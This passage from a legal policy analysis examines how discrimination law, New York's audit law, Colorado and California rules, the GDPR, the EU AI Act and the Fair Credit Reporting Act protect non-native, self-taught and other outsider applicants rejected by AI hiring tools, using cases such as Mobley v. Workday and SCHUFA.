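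Of the four strands of outsider status, non-native English has the best legal protection because it is closely tied to national origin. Regulations the EEOC issued in 1980 list English-fluency requirements, and rules that exclude people because of foreign training or education, as possible national-origin discrimination, though employers can still justify them. In 1989, a federal appeals court ruled against Manuel Fragante, a Filipino immigrant who got the top score on a written test for a clerk's job in Honolulu but was rejected after interviewers found his accent hard to follow. The court accepted that speech mattered because the clerks spent much of the day answering questions from the public. A company would have a harder time justifying a lower score for a programmer who leaves out "the".

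AI-text detectors could also raise this problem. If an employer rejected every applicant whose writing a detector flagged, 39% of honest non-native writers and 95% of native ones would get through at the rates in the 2023 experiment, a ratio of 0.41. At Plagramme's rates on the same essays, the ratio would be 0.77, still below the four-fifths threshold. Applicants would have to connect language to national origin and use data from the actual job, but I expect a detector this uneven would be hard to defend.

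Discrimination law protects applicants with a degree from an obscure American university, no formal training or an unusual career path only when that background serves as a proxy for a protected trait such as race. Marking down graduates of historically Black colleges can be race discrimination, and a filter on career gaps can exclude people who have been ill. A self-taught white American has no comparable claim, but would benefit if someone else's lawsuit got a degree filter removed.

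British and European law call the same idea indirect discrimination. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, an employer must show that a rule which disadvantages a protected group is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. British claimants have one advantage when a tool is opaque, because they don't have to explain why it disadvantages their group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic-minority civil servants had failed a promotion test more often than others, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants only had to show that the test caused the disadvantage.

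EU directives contain a similar rule, and the law on free movement of workers can protect people who have a skill without the usual certificate. In *Angonese* (2000), a bank in northern Italy accepted only one local certificate as proof that applicants spoke Italian and German. The European Court of Justice held that this was disproportionate because people could acquire and prove the same skill elsewhere. Neither system protects applicants specifically for being self-taught.

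### Mobley v. Workday

In the most important American case, Derek Mobley sued the software vendor Workday in February 2023 for discrimination by race, age and disability. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, graduated from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time, once within an hour of applying at 12:55 a.m. He did not sue any of the employers.

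Workday replied that it only supplies software. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the disparate-impact claims proceed anyway. Title VII's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of one, and Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants. She had asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly screens out everyone from historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't know, so they couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination, and without the agent theory nobody would be liable. Lin dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination and rejected his argument that Workday is an employment agency.

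The theory applies to software that takes part in the decision, not to software that applies the employer's criteria "in a rote way". *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in a law journal, says the court put spreadsheets and email programs in the second group. A vendor may therefore not be liable for a simple filter that an employer sets to reject people without degrees, though the employer would still be responsible for it.

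Workday could object that agency normally requires control, and employers don't control a model they can't inspect. Chang answers that employers can switch the tool off, reconfigure it or overrule it, and that a right to control is enough even if nobody uses it. He also argues that the theory will survive the withdrawal of the EEOC's guidance, because it rests on the wording of the statute and the ordinary law of agency. If he is right, vendors will find it harder to point to the employer's final approval, as Green feared they would.

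In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must choose to join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) applied a test close to plausibility. Its only effect was to allow people aged 40 and over to receive notice of the suit. One tool it describes, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin treated the use of such recommendations as one policy that affected everyone, however much weight each employer gave them.

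More than 15,000 people have joined the Workday AI bias case. Sources differ on what the often-quoted figure of 1.1 billion applications counts. Chang says Workday's software processed that many, while Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, says that many were rejected using it. Neither source's description tells us how many applications the AI features scored.

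Workday then argued that the age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In July she refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Her ruling of 22 June 2026 matters more to outsiders. One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has had cancer, alleges that hiring algorithms can infer poor health from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment history as an example. Lin let the claim proceed, but she didn't find that Workday's tools do this. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies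 In Part Workday’s Motion*, the dispute was over whether Hughes had permission to add the allegations. The engineer, who took time off to care for her father, would have a weaker disability claim than someone who had been ill herself.

The same ruling let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. That could help applicants who live in other states. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiff had added it without permission.

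No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. On 14 September the plaintiffs asked to represent wider classes of Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data didn't include it. It also says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes for the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and for nearly 500 that hadn't.

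That last point would be damaging if it holds up, because it suggests that something other than the AI caused the rejections. But it is hard to detect a difference between two groups of employers from a few people's applications, especially when nearly every application fails. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Workday has tested its tools for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see the data. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects it, because Workday's lawyers selected the data and used the results, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. A law that makes employers publish test results avoids this problem.

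### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, prohibits employers from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. For a tool that passes or fails applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor compares applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish the rates and ratios, the number of applicants, the source of the data and the date of the audit.

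The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although doing so would give evidence to anyone considering a lawsuit. The law also doesn't require ratios by language, school or career path, so a tool that rejected every self-taught applicant could still have a ratio of 1 for every group the audit covers.

Using the median can hide a gap even between groups the law covers. In the earlier example of weak evidence, half the insiders and half the outsiders would score above the median, a ratio of 1, although the ratio at the employer's actual cutoff was 0.27.

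Pooling data can also hide disparities, as the pymetrics records showed. The city's rules let an employer rely on an audit of several employers' data if it contributed its own. If the warehouse and finance jobs in the earlier example belonged to two employers that shared an audit, the finance firm could publish the pooled ratio of 0.92 without telling Black applicants that its own ratio was 0.67. The rules also don't settle whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

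### Employers that decide the law doesn't apply

The law covers software whose output an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", as quoted in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). The city's rules narrow this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore decide that it needs no audit because its recruiters only glance at the scores. The experiments on human reviewers give good reason to doubt such a claim, but the public can't check it.

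For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting a missing audit. The employer may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have judged its tool to be out of scope. An employer whose audit shows a poor result has a reason to decide that its tool is out of scope, so the published audits probably overrepresent good results.

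The city has done little to find out which explanation is right. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The department had received only two complaints about the law, and city staff correctly routed only three of the auditors' 12 test calls. A lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants often don't know that a tool screened them.

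The department promised improvements. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the department as more aggressive under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, but that judgement covers its work in general. Fines start at $500 for a first violation, which is unlikely to worry a large employer unless the department pursues many violations at once.

### Illinois and California

Illinois is one of two states that regulate discriminatory results instead of requiring a published audit. Since 1 January 2026, it has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring if the effect is to discriminate against protected groups. Employers also can't use postcodes as a proxy for those groups, and they must tell applicants that they use AI. The postcode rule shows that lawmakers can ban a specific proxy, but Illinois hasn't done the same for schools or career gaps.

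California's employment rules have covered automated decision systems since October 2025. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years, and their bias testing, or lack of it, is relevant to their defence against a discrimination claim. The rules also state that software that analyses an applicant's voice or facial expressions may discriminate by national origin, disability or other protected characteristics. Under older California rules, an employer may reject someone for an accent only if it materially interferes with the job, and may require proficiency in English only if there is a business necessity. These protections are more useful than New York's audit to a second-language speaker facing an automated interview, provided she can find out why she was rejected.

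### Extending audits to outsiders

An audit could report selection rates for people without degrees, with career gaps or with foreign qualifications. Most résumés already list education and dates, so this information would often be easier to get than race, which only 40% of the pymetrics applicants stated. Such an audit would also reveal penalties that discrimination claims are unlikely to expose, such as those on self-taught members of a majority group.

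The main objection is that the ratio would be hard to interpret. If a tool passes people without degrees at half the rate of graduates, the tool may be biased, or the graduates may be better at the job. Employers under pressure to improve the figure might pass weaker applicants, or drop the tool and let recruiters apply the same preference without a record. The ratio would also be unreliable for small groups, and impossible to calculate for features with no clear categories, such as an unusual writing style. Asking for people's first language would give employers sensitive information that many applicants would rather not share.

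To test for bias based on writing style or language, auditors could instead use a correspondence audit. They would rewrite real applications in plainer or less fluent English and publish how many results changed, without asking applicants what their first language is.

I think there is a good case for publishing selection rates by degree, career gaps and foreign education, if each rate covers a single job and uses the employer's real cutoff. An employer with a low ratio between groups' rates should have to produce evidence that its tool is valid, such as interview results for a random sample of the people the tool rejected, but the ratio alone shouldn't count as discrimination. These rules would achieve little under New York's current definition, because an employer that disliked its figures could still decide that the law didn't apply to it.

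## Rights to an explanation, a challenge and a human decision

An audit can show that a tool passes too few people from some group, but it doesn't help an applicant the tool has already rejected. She needs a practical way to learn of an automated decision, challenge it and have it reversed, which is called contestability. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) observed that American proposals for regulating AI mostly set rules for whole systems, and argued for adding an individual right to contest decisions, modelled on due process.

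To reverse a wrong rejection, the engineer must find out that the employer used a tool, get the reasons for her rejection, submit a challenge, reach a person who can overrule the tool, and obtain a remedy while the job is still open. If four in five applicants got past each step, only about a third would complete all five.

She also needs grounds for overturning the decision. If the software misread her eight-month career gap as eight years, any reviewer can see the mistake. But if it rejected her for having no degree, the employer can reply that it wants graduates, and requiring a degree is usually legal. A right to human review gets her application a second look without obliging the employer to value eight years of programming projects.

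### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. An employer may still automate such a decision if this is necessary to enter into a contract, if the applicant explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the employer must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

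European data protection regulators have accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. That need can justify the automation, but the employer must still involve a person in the decision if an applicant asks.

Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an employer could avoid it by having a recruiter approve the software's choices without reading anything. The Court of Justice of the EU narrowed this gap in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a low score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the bank couldn't have explained the score, so the applicant would have got no explanation from either company. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws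 strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal.

The same reasoning applies to a recruiter who uses software to rank 2,400 applicants and reads only the top 240. Nobody decided to reject the person in 1,500th place, so the ranking determined the outcome and Article 22 should apply. It shouldn't apply if the recruiter reads every file and often disagrees with the scores. The court gave no percentage that separates these cases, but records of how often recruiters override the software would help to distinguish them. An employer whose recruiters overrule only one rejection in a hundred would struggle to show that the recruiters make the decisions.

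A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), concerned what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Handing over a formula isn't enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be sufficient. An employer could tell the engineer, for example, that she would have passed with a degree, or without the career gap. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

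This is the strongest right to reasons that a rejected applicant has in this section. It also covers simple filters, because Article 22 applies to any automated processing. Its main weaknesses are that the applicant has to know she can ask, and that the employer has a month to reply, or up to three months if the request is complex, and may have filled the job by then. The European Commission also proposed in November 2025 to let companies rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

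### The AI Act's new dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply whether or not a decision was solely automated. Annex III classifies as high-risk AI systems used for recruitment, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Article 14 requires vendors to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the output. Article 26 requires employers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell applicants that the system is in use.

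Article 86 lets a person who has suffered a significant adverse decision ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a recruiter made the final choice. It does not give her a right to have the decision reconsidered. The act also excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so an employer can use a simple filter to reject everyone without a degree and owe them nothing under the act.

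The high-risk rules for recruitment systems, including Articles 14 and 26, now apply from 2 December 2027, not 2 August 2026 as older papers say. The Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus (Euronews, 2025), and the European Union published the final amending regulation on 24 July 2026. The law firm Cooley explains that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance weren't ready.

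The amendment to the act didn't postpone Article 86, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the article that classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. An applicant rejected today therefore probably can't use Article 86.

Some applicants will wait much longer for the act's protections because, under the amended transitional rule, it applies to a high-risk system already on the market before December 2027 only if the system's design later changes significantly. A vendor that launched a screening tool in 2025 could keep selling the same model to new employers without meeting the new requirements. Many tools change every few months, and it is unclear how much retraining counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

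### The United Kingdom after the 2025 act

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then loosened Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, employers have been able to make significant decisions solely by software on most ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. They no longer need to show that the decision is necessary for a contract, has the person's explicit consent or is authorised by a specific law. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

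In return, an employer must tell the applicant about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement, so the rules still apply when a recruiter approves the system's decision without reviewing it. British courts may consider *SCHUFA* but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

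The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations in November 2024. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics, and that some guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names. The regulator expects recruiters to tell applicants how a tool uses their information and how they can challenge an automated decision. That would let the engineer complete the first and third steps, but neither the audit nor the act gives her reason to expect a different answer.

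### Colorado's replacement law

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI decisions, which would have required employers to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. The law never took effect. After several delays, a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). In May, the governor signed a narrower replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and is mostly about notice, explanation and review.

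The new law covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking applicants. An employer can't avoid the law just by having a person make the final choice. A degree filter should be covered, and so should an AI-text detector that classifies cover letters. But the law exempts spam filtering, so an employer might try to describe a filter for mass-produced applications as a spam filter.

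Employers must announce in advance that they use such software, but a prominent notice on the careers page is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, they must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, explain her rights, and tell her how to request more information. If she asks, she can learn the tool's name, version and developer, and what categories of personal data it used. Employers must make all this reasonably accessible to people with limited English, which few other laws on automated decisions require.

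She can also correct inaccurate personal data and ask for human review. The reviewer must be trained, have access to primary evidence such as her application, have the authority to override the decision, and not default to the software's output. The experiments on human reviewers suggest that conditions close to these are necessary. But the employer only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the act doesn't define. The act also entitles the reviewer, but not expressly the applicant, to know the main factors behind the score. She may have to argue against a score without knowing what lowered it, and she can't demand that the score itself be corrected.

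The attorney general can fill some of these gaps through detailed rules, which are due by the day the law takes effect. The law blog Byte Back (2026) describes an August draft that sets standards for the explanations and the human review. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules at the October hearing.

Enforcement looks weak. An applicant can't sue under the act, and until 2030 the attorney general must normally give an employer 60 days to fix a violation, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time employee's time.

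### California's exception for hiring

California's rules on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027, but they cover fewer employers and fewer tools. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, only fairly large businesses, or those that handle a lot of personal information, have to comply. The rules also cover only software that replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who merely approves a list would not count as involved, but one who looks briefly at each file might.

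California's rules require a business to notify covered applicants before it uses the software. Applicants can later ask how the software processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. This is more informative than Colorado's explanation, since the engineer could see her own score. Inside Privacy notes that California's rules also cover independent contractors, whereas Colorado covers only work that could create an employer-employee relationship. A freelancer rejected by an online marketplace is therefore more likely to be covered in California.

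A business must generally let people opt out of the software or appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. An employer doesn't have to offer either if it uses the software only to assess ability to do the job, and if the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Most résumé screeners are sold for this purpose. The engineer could therefore learn that she scored 34 out of 100 but have no right to appeal to a human reviewer.

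The exception gives employers a reason to test their tools, since they would have to show that the software works. But an applicant has no easy way to check that, and penalising self-taught people isn't unlawful discrimination. Urban, who had argued for a right to contest, chaired the California Privacy Protection Agency, which adopted the rules, and signed its *Notice Publication/Regulations Submission* (2025). Even so, the rules left most hiring software outside that right.

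### Applicant scores as consumer reports

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a much older law, might give applicants more rights. It regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers. On 20 January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, a vendor whose clients include Microsoft and PayPal, claiming that its applicant scores are reports of this kind. They allege that Eightfold secretly compiled dossiers on applicants and scored their likelihood of success from 0 to 5 (National Law Review, *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, 2026). The software also attached labels such as "team player" and "introvert", according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Eightfold disputes the claims (Fortune, 2026). By April the case had moved to a federal court in California.

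If the theory succeeds, an employer would have to tell applicants about the report and get their permission first. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, the employer would have to give her a copy and a summary of her rights. Seeing the report while the employer could still change its mind would be a big advantage. If she disputed the contents, the vendor would have to investigate, normally within 30 days. She could also sue for violations herself and, if a violation was wilful, claim $100 to $1,000 in damages without proving a financial loss.

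The main legal question is whether Eightfold assembles reports on people or supplies software that employers use to evaluate their own applicants. The plaintiffs' case is strongest if Eightfold adds information that the applicants didn't submit. A tool that only compares a résumé with a job description looks more like software. The US consumer finance regulator issued guidance in 2024 that took a view similar to the plaintiffs', but withdrew it in 2025.

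Even a complete victory would be of limited help to outsiders, because the act lets people dispute only information that is inaccurate or incomplete. If a report correctly states that the engineer has no degree and the model scores her low for it, she has no obvious error to dispute. The act would be more useful to someone whose foreign qualification the software failed to recognise.

### Whether these rights cover grants and papers

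Article 22 of the GDPR isn't limited to particular sectors, so it can apply to grant decisions. A proposal or manuscript linked to a named author is probably personal data, because the Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's exam answers are. Losing a grant can change a researcher's career, which makes it easier to show a significant effect. In the UKRI-funded call that used AI triage without a human check, the British version of these rules may well have entitled named researchers to human intervention, though this is less clear if the university was legally the applicant. The "la Caixa" scheme would probably fall outside Article 22 because its checkers overrule the software so often.

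A journal rejection is a harder case because the author can submit the paper elsewhere the next day, so a court might not consider the effect significant enough. Rejection from a conference with one deadline a year does more damage, especially if the conference rejects papers above a detector threshold without appeal, as a NeurIPS track did. But NeurIPS is an American organisation, and the GDPR would apply to it only in some cases, such as if it offered services to people in the EU.

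The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, admission to education and essential public benefits, but not research grants or publishing. A fellowship that comes with a job might count as recruitment. Colorado's list is similar. Under it, a scholarship could be an "education opportunity", but a research grant would be hard to classify as an essential government service, and the list includes nothing like journal publishing. California's rules cover neither grants nor publication, and they apply to businesses, which excludes most universities and charities.

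Funders and journals have their own procedures, usually narrow ones. Applicants for EU research money can request a review within 30 days, but only of how the evaluation was conducted, not of the proposal's merit. If a reviewer secretly had an AI write the assessment, that would be a procedural error, but the engineer could hardly prove it while records of AI use are so poor. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which many journals belong to, expects editors to have a way for authors to appeal, but doesn't guarantee that a different person will decide the appeal.

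The table shows the engineer's case at each of the five steps, assuming that software played a large part in each rejection and a person formally approved it.

| Step | Job in Colorado in 2027 | EU research grant | Journal paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learn that a tool was used | Yes, if she reads the notice | Only if the funder discloses it | Only if the journal discloses it |
| Get reasons | The tool's role, but perhaps not the deciding factors | Evaluators' comments, which may not mention AI | Often a short standard letter |
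| Submit a challenge | Yes | Yes, about procedure | Yes, if the journal accepts appeals |
| Reach someone who can overrule | If commercially reasonable | Yes, but not on merit | Often the editor who rejected it |
| Obtain a remedy | Reconsideration, perhaps after someone else has the job | Re-evaluation if the error mattered | Reconsideration, or submission elsewhere |

In hiring, she is most likely to be stopped at the fourth step, when the employer decides that a review would cost too much. With a grant or a paper, she may never get past the first step, because the rejection will be signed by a panel or an editor and she will have no reason to suspect that software was involved.

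### Cost, gaming and trade secrets

Employers object that a right to human review brings back the work that screening tools were meant to save. Suppose an employer rejects 2,160 of 2,400 applicants and a proper review takes ten minutes. If 5% of those rejected ask for one, the reviews take 18 hours, which is manageable for an employer that size. If everyone asks, they take 360 hours, or nine working weeks. The higher figure is conceivable because software that applies for jobs automatically could also file appeals automatically.

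The US Chamber of Commerce made a related complaint about Colorado. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes that the state published no estimate of what compliance would cost, and asks for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. The state has so far answered that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The complaint is fair, but nobody can produce a good estimate without knowing how many people will appeal. An employer could keep the cost down by asking each applicant to identify a specific error or evidence that the tool missed. That would help the engineer, who can point to her projects, more than an applicant who can't discover why the tool scored her low.

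The strength of the gaming objection depends on what the explanation reveals. If the engineer learns that a degree would have got her through, other applicants can't easily exploit this, because employers can check degrees. If she learns that the model favors résumés that repeat the job advertisement, other applicants will copy the wording. But repeating an advertisement has little to do with ability, and keeping the rule secret mainly protects applicants who have already guessed it. The objection does hold for detectors, because someone who knew the exact threshold could rewrite AI-generated text until it passed.

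Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse an explanation. An applicant needs to know which facts about her mattered, and an employer can tell her that without revealing the model's weights. Colorado allows a company to withhold a trade secret but requires it to tell the applicant that it has done so. The European approach protects her better because someone other than the company decides whether the trade secret justifies withholding information.

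### Who uses the right to appeal

Almost no figures exist on how many rejected applicants use these rights. Starting in 2028, Colorado's attorney general will report each year on enforcement actions and the time given to employers to correct violations, but the act doesn't require a count of applicants who asked for a review or of those who succeeded.

Evidence from health insurance suggests that few rejected applicants would appeal. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that people with insurance bought through HealthCare.gov appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, although insurers reversed 44% of appealed denials. Appeals in hiring may be even rarer, because job applicants can apply elsewhere and have less information than patients, who usually know what treatment they were denied and what it costs.

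Outsiders may also appeal less often than insiders. They are less likely to know someone who can tell them a rejection looks odd, and a second-language speaker may have to argue her case in the language that counted against her. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for the way elites get human attention while automated systems handle everyone else. A well-connected applicant who can email the hiring manager may not need a formal appeal.

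Whether appeals help outsiders overall depends on how large this difference is. In the earlier example, the tool shortlisted 50% of strong insiders and 25% of strong outsiders, a ratio of 0.5. Suppose reviewers reinstate every strong applicant who appeals. If 30% of those rejected in each group appeal, the rates rise to 65% and 47.5%, and the ratio improves to 0.73. If 30% of rejected insiders but 5% of rejected outsiders appeal, the outsiders' rate rises to just under 29%, and the ratio falls to 0.44. In this example, appeals widen the gap whenever rejected outsiders appeal less than a third as often as rejected insiders.

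Outsiders would depend less on appeals if employers and funders checked rejected applications without being asked. Another option is a group right to contest AI systems, which *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* argues for. An organisation of immigrants or self-taught programmers could then challenge a tool on behalf of people who would never do so alone.

A single appeal can also help other applicants. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, about AI in government, points out that a challenge to one decision can reveal errors throughout a system. If the engineer proves that a parser misread her employment dates because she wrote them in a foreign format, the employer should correct the parser and recheck everyone rejected for the same reason. None of the individual rights to review described here clearly requires the employer to recheck those other applicants.
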